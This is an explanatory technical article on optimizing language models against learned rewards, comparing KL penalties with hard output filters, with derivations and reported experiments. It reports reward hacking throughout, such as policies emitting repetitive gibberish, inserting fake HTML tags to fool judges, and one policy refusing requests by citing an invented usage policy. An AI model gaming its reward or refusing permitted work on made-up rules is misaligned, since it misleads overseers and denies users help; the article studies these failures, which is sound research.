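# Hard output filters and soft divergence penalties when optimizing language models against learned rewards

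## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Training on large amounts of text brings those probabilities close to what people write, which is not the same as what people want from an assistant, so developers train the model further. Because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, developers first train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several stages in training a modern model, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

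The reward model's scores only approximate human judgment, so tuning a language model hard enough against them tends to produce bad text that scores well. Engineers limit this in two main ways. A hard filter applies a yes-or-no check to a single output, such as whether it is fluent, short enough or properly ended, and excludes any output that fails, however high its score. A KL penalty grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from that of the model it started from.

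### Policies, reward models and optimizers

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being optimized, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, written π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before optimization. Nearly everything that makes the policy's output readable is already present before it receives any reward, so optimization can damage abilities the model already has. A program that learns a board game doesn't usually face this risk because it starts from random moves.

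A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its usual form is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. The training data are comparisons, because people give absolute marks unreliably: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted as labelers got used to the changing output. So a labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, connects such choices to scores. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets

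P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which complicates assigning a fixed score by hand.

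The proxy reward is the score being optimized. It may come from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a hand-written rule. The true reward is what the designers want, and a reward hack is a kind of output with high proxy reward and low true reward.

There are three common ways to optimize a language model against a proxy reward. One is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the responses that scored above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. Over thousands of updates, the policy can diverge far from its reference model.

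Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every query.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same generate-and-score step to make training data. Developers sample perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep those with the highest reward, and train the model on them as if they were example answers.

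### The rise and fall of the true reward

Observing how a proxy reward fails requires measuring the true reward as well, and human judgments are expensive to collect at every step of a run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores along the way. They used no KL penalty except in one set of runs, so their main curves show the effects of optimization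 without it.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, levelled off, and then fell. This last stage is called overoptimization. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns a higher proxy reward on new prompts too, but a higher proxy reward no longer indicates a higher gold reward.

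Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the curves. Their yardstick is the KL divergence between policy and reference: the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference's, measured in nats. With d for the square root of that quantity and R for the gain in gold reward, best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α gives the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the downward bend. It follows that the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the fit is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The best-of-n formula came from samples of up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted a run with n = 60,000, at about 10 nats. That makes it more than a curve drawn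 through known points.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the KL divergence at which gold reward starts to fall depends mainly on the proxy, although two policy sizes are limited evidence.

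If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy predicts. But if the noise is normally distributed, the true reward still rises with the proxy, so such noise cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policy leaving the region in which the proxy learned its scores. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy can keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They offer this as an interpretation and did not isolate it in an experiment. It matters because the case for penalizing divergence from the reference policy rests largely on the idea that the proxy is reliable near the reference and unreliable far from it.

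The 2022 experiments used models that were small by today's standards, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. The gold model also has a common origin with its proxies, so it may share errors with them that a human judge would not make. The pattern has nonetheless appeared widely since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across model sizes and training methods, including direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

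Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a given amount of preference data allows one to optimize. The achievable gain in true reward, they found, grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

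where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, an upper limit on the KL divergence. They proved the bound for an idealized model, in which optimization amounts to picking from a list of random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, and in their experiments the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. As long as K is the smaller of the two terms, a looser budget buys more true reward. Beyond that it buys nothing and invites overoptimization. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: each further nat of useful budget takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

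The same rise and fall appears when the proxy is a language model acting as judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. The reward was the weighted share of each prompt's criteria that a weaker judge marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, too expensive to use in training, graded the same responses to a separate set of test prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score had dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge may also be wrong, but if it were too strict by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout and would not fall while the weaker judge's rose. Yang and colleagues concede that it is harder to rule out errors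 that change along with the policy.

The true reward does not always fall under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-n under this proxy never does systematic harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors occur in the outputs that optimization favors.

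### Two brakes in one early system

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had already used both constraints in 2019. They tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers chose the best of four candidates, so the researchers trained the reward model with a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula.

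The researchers used a KL penalty as the soft constraint. They reduced each output's reward by β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. In the two fiction tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. Ten nats is a large divergence, at which the policy's outputs are, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference.

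The researchers used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the fiction tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. Labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The proxy therefore left out part of the true reward by design.

An appendix to the paper has samples from a policy trained without the penalty. A classifier of product reviews stood in for human labelers and rewarded positive sentiment. The policy continued three unrelated passages of fiction with practically the same text: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive on average. The researchers also tried a bonus for entropy, which rewards variety. This produced more varied gibberish with the same score, so the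 main fault was the loss of any tie to natural language, not the lack of variety.

Ziegler and colleagues used a hard filter to control where the text ended. They showed labelers only fiction continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24 (a token is a word or a piece of one), resampling until a continuation passed and then cutting it off at the period. For summaries, the filter required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Whole sentences are easier to judge, and the paper calls the period rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence.

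The rule excluded outputs without the period from what labelers saw, but in training those outputs received a fixed reward of −1, whatever else they contained. This was a mild penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward model so that the reference policy's outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so −1 was only one standard deviation below the average. A correctly ended continuation that the reward model scored at −2 therefore received a lower reward than one with no period.

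Such a rule also constrains only the feature it checks. A string of repeated adverbs with a period after the twentieth token passes. The KL penalty can also let bad output through, as one bug showed. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while being optimized for the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low. By the time the researchers woke up, the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, even when the prompt was innocent.

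The summarization results are less extreme and more typical. With both constraints in place, the policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and when they checked 30 summaries per dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only supported statements. But labelers may also have been looking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to pass that test. Under either explanation, the constraints were poorly suited to preventing copying, because a copied sentence ends properly, as the filter requires, and the reference policy that the divergence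 penalty compares against already copied now and then.

According to Lambert, these penalties are still the most popular way to restrain RLHF, though many recipes for training reasoning models now turn them off. Hand-written checks on format and length are also still used. Some exclude outputs that fail, while others give them a low score, as with the missing period. Filters and penalties can seem like stricter and looser versions of the same precaution, which raises the question of whether excluding outputs restrains reward hacking differently from penalizing distance.

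## What a KL penalty does to the policy

For a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact distribution that training aims at. Fix a prompt and let y stand for any possible response to it. The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weights in the sum are the policy's own probabilities, so the order of the two distributions matters. A response that the policy produces far more often than the reference does adds a lot to the total, while one that the policy has stopped producing adds nothing.

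The penalized objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's responses. The weight β has units of reward per nat (it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). At β = 0.1, an extra nat of divergence pays for itself only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

### The best policy under a penalty

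Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide each term by Z to get a proper distribution:

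π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, which requires only that β is positive and the reward is bounded above.

The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It multiplies the odds of response a over response b by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). This factor depends only on the difference in reward, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect, and responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. A one-point difference in reward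 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization solves the same formula for the reward, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The result is r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown Z cancels and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The method has no separate penalty term, but it still uses a reference policy and a β.

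A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly. By the identity for J(π), the best policy it can represent is then the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). Dymetman argues that ranking policies this way is undesirable when rewards are either 0 or 1, because the ranking depends more and more on the share of outputs that earn a 1 as β shrinks. A policy that repeats a few such outputs can then outrank a varied one that sometimes fails.

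### Collapse without the penalty, and the Bayesian reading

With β = 0, the objective is just the average reward, and a policy maximizes it by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would give the same answer every time. If several responses tie for the top score, any distribution over them is optimal, including one that always gives the same response. GPT-2, trained without a penalty in 2019, collapsed onto a reward hack and produced near-identical strings of adverbs.

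It is less clear whether collapse is always bad. Korbak and colleagues concede that one may want only the best translation or summary, but they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

Their account treats training with the penalty as a Bayesian update, in which evidence revises a prior belief. The reference policy is the prior. If rewards are never above zero, e^(r(y)) can be read as the probability that response y is acceptable. For example, r(y) might be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses, given that they are acceptable, as π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) divided by a constant, which is π* with β = 1. Other values of β change the strength of the evidence, and halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice.

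On this Bayesian reading, the penalty helps define the goal. The reference policy contains knowledge about language that the reward model lacks, and the tilt combines that knowledge with the reward. The protection is limited because updating on wrong evidence gives a wrong posterior. If the reward model badly overrates some kind of text, it supplies strong evidence for that text, and only a low prior probability under the reference policy counts against it. Korbak and colleagues say that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

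### The price of a rare output

How much protection does a low prior probability give? Suppose the reference produces some kind of output with probability p, and optimization raises this to α. The cheapest way to do so leaves the relative probabilities unchanged within that kind of output and within everything else. The divergence is then

α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a policy produces a reward hack in half its responses, while the reference produces it once in a million, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities. The hack contributes 0.5 × log(500,000), or about 6.56 nats, to the KL divergence, and the other responses contribute 0.5 × log(0.5), or about −0.35. The total is about 6.2 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.62 points of reward. In Ziegler and colleagues' fiction tasks, where the KL targets were 6 and 10 nats, a hack this rare could have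 made up roughly half the output.

The KL divergence needed to raise a hack's frequency from p to α grows slowly as the hack gets rarer under the reference, because it depends on the logarithm of p. At α = one half, a hack ten times rarer adds only about 1.15 nats. Common faults require far less divergence. If the reference copies a sentence from its source in 10% of summaries, raising this to 90% requires under 1.8 nats. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against faults that the reference already has.

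The tilt also determines how suddenly a hack takes over. Suppose the one-in-a-million hack scores Δ points more than every other response, and the others all score the same. Its odds under π* are then about 10⁻⁶ · e^(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, the hack makes up about 2% of the output when Δ is 1.0, half when Δ is 1.38, and more than 98% when Δ is 1.8. A modest error in the reward model, or a modest cut in β, can therefore make a rare response the most common one.

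If the reference gives an output zero probability, no finite reward can make the policy produce it, because the tilt multiplies zero by a finite number. Aouad and colleagues use the same fact when divergence is capped: any policy with finite divergence must give zero probability wherever the reference does. This rarely applies literally to language models. Their output layer gives every token some probability, so the penalty discourages unlikely strings but rules out almost none. Producing an output half the time when its reference probability is 10^−100 would require a divergence of about 115 nats.

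### Penalties, budgets and tokens

Unlike a penalty, a KL budget K puts no price on divergence below the limit. The two forms nevertheless have the same solutions, by a standard argument called Lagrangian duality. To maximize E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, one attaches a multiplier β to the limit and maximizes

E[r(y)] − β (KL(π‖π_ref) − K).

βK is a constant, so this is equivalent to the penalized objective. Each budget tight enough to constrain the policy has a matching β, and the best policy within that budget is an exponential tilt. This β is the extra reward that one more nat of budget would bring, so it falls as the budget grows.

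Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a fixed KL penalty allows more divergence when the reward model's scores happen to be more widely spread. A budget, which sets a limit on KL divergence, is unaffected by this. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence, which made their penalty work as a budget. But when a budget applies to the average over prompts, individual prompts can exceed it. An average of 1 nat can consist of 20 nats on one prompt in twenty and none on the rest.

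Rafailov and colleagues found that β only loosely determines how far a policy diverges from its reference. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three variants of direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. At the same β, the smallest model diverged much more than the larger ones. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased, and at lower values of β they peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

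The researchers found that the length of a response predicted the change in its log probability more closely in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features such as length. If so, a tighter budget is not simply safer, because it can favor a crude hack over a subtle improvement.

The KL penalty can be applied to a whole response or token by token. A model generates one token at a time, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token has its own KL penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end. The token penalties add up to the whole-response penalty, so the objective is the same either way.

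Reporting KL divergence as an average per token can be misleading, however. The 6.2 nats that the one-in-a-million hack requires come to only 0.0062 nats per token in a 1,000-token response.

Summing the penalty over tokens also means that long passages account for most of it. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) splits a reasoning trace into stretches of generated text, typically 100 to 500 tokens long, and the decisions between them. Each stretch contributes hundreds of terms to the sum, while each decision contributes one. The sum does not weight tokens by how much they matter to the outcome.

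*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies this to training without answer keys, where a response earns reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. The policy can secure that reward by always giving the same final answer. Changing only the answer incurs a penalty on a handful of tokens, while changing the reasoning to match would incur one on hundreds. This argument does not rest on measured penalties, and a short change incurs a small penalty only if the reference model already gives it a reasonable probability. That is often true of final answers. If the reference model gives some answer 10% of the time, switching to it entirely adds only 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

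### What the penalty buys

At a given divergence, the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward any policy can have. The true reward does not appear in the formula, so experiments are needed to find out whether it also increases.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty by varying its weight, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping training at that point would have. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without improving the gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

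"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result for the KL penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings. The algorithm it used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This slowed the growth of divergence from the original model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons the paper could not explain. A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, because a run that settles by itself is easier to manage than one that must be halted at the right moment. But without a gold reward, choosing the penalty's weight, β, is as hard as choosing when to stop.

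KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the learned or the true reward, and a well-targeted change can substantially alter behavior with little divergence.

The √min(log M, K) scaling law of Aouad and colleagues rests on an upper limit to what divergence can buy. In their idealized model, the true rewards of the possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses among them without knowing the rewards. For any positive number t, they show that the gain in true reward is at most

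K/t + tσ²/2.

This expression reaches its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. A budget of 2 nats can therefore raise the average true reward by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit of the same form, with roughly log(pM) in place of K, where p is now the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The researchers therefore advise increasing the budget in step with log(pM).

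The experiments tested the law on exponential tilts as well as on best-of-n. For each of 128 test prompts, they reweighted 8,192 responses from the reference policy by the tilt formula. The predicted dependence on M fitted almost equally well under both methods, which supports the law for the policy that a KL penalty aims at. The experiments did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, which may produce a different policy.

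### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

The reasoning-training recipes of 2025 and 2026 that omit the KL penalty usually take their reward from a rule that checks the final answer. This reward is harder to fool than a learned one, and a useful policy may have to move far from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

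Researchers have also dropped the KL penalty when training against rewards that are easier to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against language-model judges and left the penalty out because it had not improved performance. One 8-billion-parameter policy learned to refuse a request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Much larger judges gave such responses high scores.

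Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use no explicit penalty. They modify the reward to guard the policy against errors in the reward model, and use KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO.

However, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own certainty.

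Another option is to keep the penalty but reset the reference to the current policy every few hundred steps. The tilt formula predicts that each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r(y)/β), so after k rounds the total factor is e^(kr(y)/β), the same as at the optimum of a single run with penalty β/k. In Bayesian terms, the policy has updated k times on the same evidence. Resets should therefore have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

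Ackermann and colleagues found, however, that resetting the reference policy worked better than using a suitably weaker fixed penalty. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. The two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β in stages to match the theoretical optimum after each reset narrowed the gap but did not close it. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the other three policies and left the last practically unchanged at about 82%. The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but real runs with the same theoretical endpoint can produce policies of different quality.

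Their explanation is that a reward hack is often a sharp peak in the reward, where the hack scores very well but a slightly altered version scores much worse. True quality rarely changes that abruptly, so a sharp peak suggests an error in the reward model. They observed that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is also more accurate.

Gradient regularization favors flatness by penalizing steepness directly, with no term that ties the policy to a reference. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. The gradient's length measures how fast the expected reward changes as the model's weights change. In practice, the algorithm computes a gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses the difference between the two to correct the update.

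The researchers compared the methods on general instructions and grade-school mathematics. The reward came from a model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano for the instructions, and from either a rule or a small language-model judge for the mathematics. The figures below are percentage win rates against reference responses for the instructions and percentage test accuracy for the mathematics. The researchers did not report resets for mathematics.

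| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No constraint | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
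| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The value of the KL penalty depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. With a reward model, the penalty helped at every policy size. With a judge, the larger policy scored 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it. Policies trained against the judge without the penalty learned to raise their scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule, there was little exploitation to prevent, and the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty, because the researchers tuned β for the instruction tasks but fixed it at 0.05 for mathematics.

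The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 in total for passing several format checks. The unconstrained 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on the format, which was easier to learn. It followed the format slightly better than the policy with gradient regularization, but its answers were less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a kind of reward hacking, although neither part of the reward was hackable by itself.

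Gradient regularization had the best result in every row, but the models were small, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter mathematics results are averages over several runs. When the researchers repeated the instruction experiment with a more accurate reward model, resets did slightly better. The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions with a distance between them, which text does not naturally have. The researchers also warn that the method could encourage reward hacking if a proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, where it overrates a whole class of outputs by about the same amount. They know of no such case.

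## What a hard filter does to the policy

A KL penalty discourages unwanted outputs, whereas a hard filter rules them out. A filter is a function b that takes a single output and returns 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The outputs that pass form the pass set, F.

### Filtering as conditioning

Filtering the reference policy sets the probability of every failing output to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one:

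π_F(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / P(F),

where P(F) is the probability that an output of the reference policy passes. This is the ordinary conditional distribution of the reference policy's outputs, given that they pass.

Outputs that pass the filter keep their relative probabilities. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass, the ratio is still 100 after filtering. The filter therefore preserves the model's knowledge among passing outputs but does not correct errors there, because it raises the probability of the false sentence by the same factor as the true one.

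The formula comes from research on controlled text generation. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguishes pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy, from distributional ones, which apply to the outputs as a whole, such as a rule that half of all generated biographies should be about women. The researchers looked for the distribution that meets a set of constraints with the least KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies the original probabilities by an indicator, which is 0 for excluded outputs and 1 for the rest, and by an exponential weight of the same form as the tilt under a KL penalty. With only pointwise constraints, the exponential weight drops out, leaving π_F. A filter cannot enforce the rule about biographies, because no single biography violates it. By training toward an exponentially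 weighted target, the researchers raised the share of one model's biographies that were about women from about 7% to about 36%.

A short calculation shows that π_F is the closest distribution to the reference that always passes. Let π be any policy whose outputs all pass. Within F, π_ref(y) equals P(F) π_F(y), and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_F) + log(1/P(F)).

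The last term is the same for every such policy, and the term before it is zero only when π = π_F. Every such policy therefore has a divergence from the reference of at least log(1/P(F)) nats, and π_F achieves that minimum. The minimum is 0.105 nats if 90% of the reference's outputs pass the filter, 0.69 if half pass, and 4.6 if 1% pass. It does not depend on the quality of the rejected outputs, so it is the same 0.105 nats whether a filter removes the best tenth of outputs or the worst tenth.

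The identity also shows that a filter puts no limit on KL(π‖π_F), which measures how far the policy moves within the pass set. An optimizer can still concentrate the policy on whichever passing outputs have the highest proxy reward.

A KL penalty can also lead to π_F. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and 10% of the reference's outputs fail. At β = 0.1, the tilt reduces the share of failures to about 0.0005%. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches π_F, although at exactly zero a policy that always produces the same passing output does equally well. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account includes yes-or-no requirements, such as that a dialogue system must never curse, as another way to turn a preference into a target distribution.

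### Sampling from the filtered policy

The simplest way to sample from π_F is rejection sampling, which draws from the reference policy until an output passes. It reproduces π_F exactly and takes 1/P(F) draws on average, or about 1.1 when 90% of outputs pass and 10,000 when one in 10,000 does.

Fine-tuning a model on its own passing outputs makes failures rarer but never impossible, as Kim and colleagues point out, because the trained model still gives every token some probability. Blocking forbidden tokens during generation guarantees a pass but distorts the distribution. Suppose a filter bans the word "malaria", and the reference policy follows a certain passage about mosquitoes with that word 90% of the time. Filtering whole outputs makes the passage roughly ten times rarer, since nine in ten of its continuations fail. Blocking the word instead leaves the passage as common as before and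 makes each of its other continuations ten times more probable.

A proof in the same paper shows that, unless P = NP, no fast token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution in general. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. For example, a model might write a logic puzzle followed by an attempted solution, which the filter checks. After filtering, only solvable puzzles have any probability, so a fast model that matched this distribution could be used to tell quickly which puzzles have solutions. Kim and colleagues therefore train a model to approximate π_F and apply rejection sampling to its outputs. Rejection sampling guarantees that every final output passes the filter, and the training reduces the number of rejected samples.

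A hard target is also difficult to train toward because a yes-or-no rule treats near misses the same as any other failure. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to find a policy's worst outputs. They tried defining its target with a cutoff, which kept only outputs whose reward was below a threshold, and with an exponential weight, which favored lower rewards. In limited tests, the cutoff did worse. The researchers suspect this is because the cutoff provides no learning signal when no sample falls below the threshold, whereas the exponential weight always favors the lowest-reward samples in a batch.

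### Rules in use

Most filters in training pipelines check fluency, repetition, length or format. The same outputs pass whether a pipeline discards failing outputs or gives them a low reward.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. A text has a perplexity of 12 if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives its tokens is 1/12. A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is above a fixed threshold. *KnowRL* (2025) describes such a filter in a reinforcement learning loop where a model proposes tasks and is rewarded when its own judgments of them agree. The model learned that certain keywords and phrasings produced more agreement and began proposing tasks that were too simple or too complex. To counter this, the researchers added several filters, including one that discards tasks whose perplexity under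 the base model is too high.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a perplexity filter to detect manipulated prompts and sets the threshold as low as possible without rejecting any of the original samples. A filter set this way rejects almost no ordinary text, but it isn't guaranteed to catch manipulated prompts.

Repetition filters count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and machine-generated training data, discards a generated document if any 5-gram repeats more than twice. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyze cyber threats, applies a looser limit to reasoning that will be reused as training data. It rejects a response of at least 30 tokens if its repetition score reaches 0.70 for 3-grams or 0.75 for 4-grams. Such a score is normally the share of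 n-grams that have already occurred in the text. Minerva's filter also compares nearby sentences, so it can also catch loops whose wording changes slightly.

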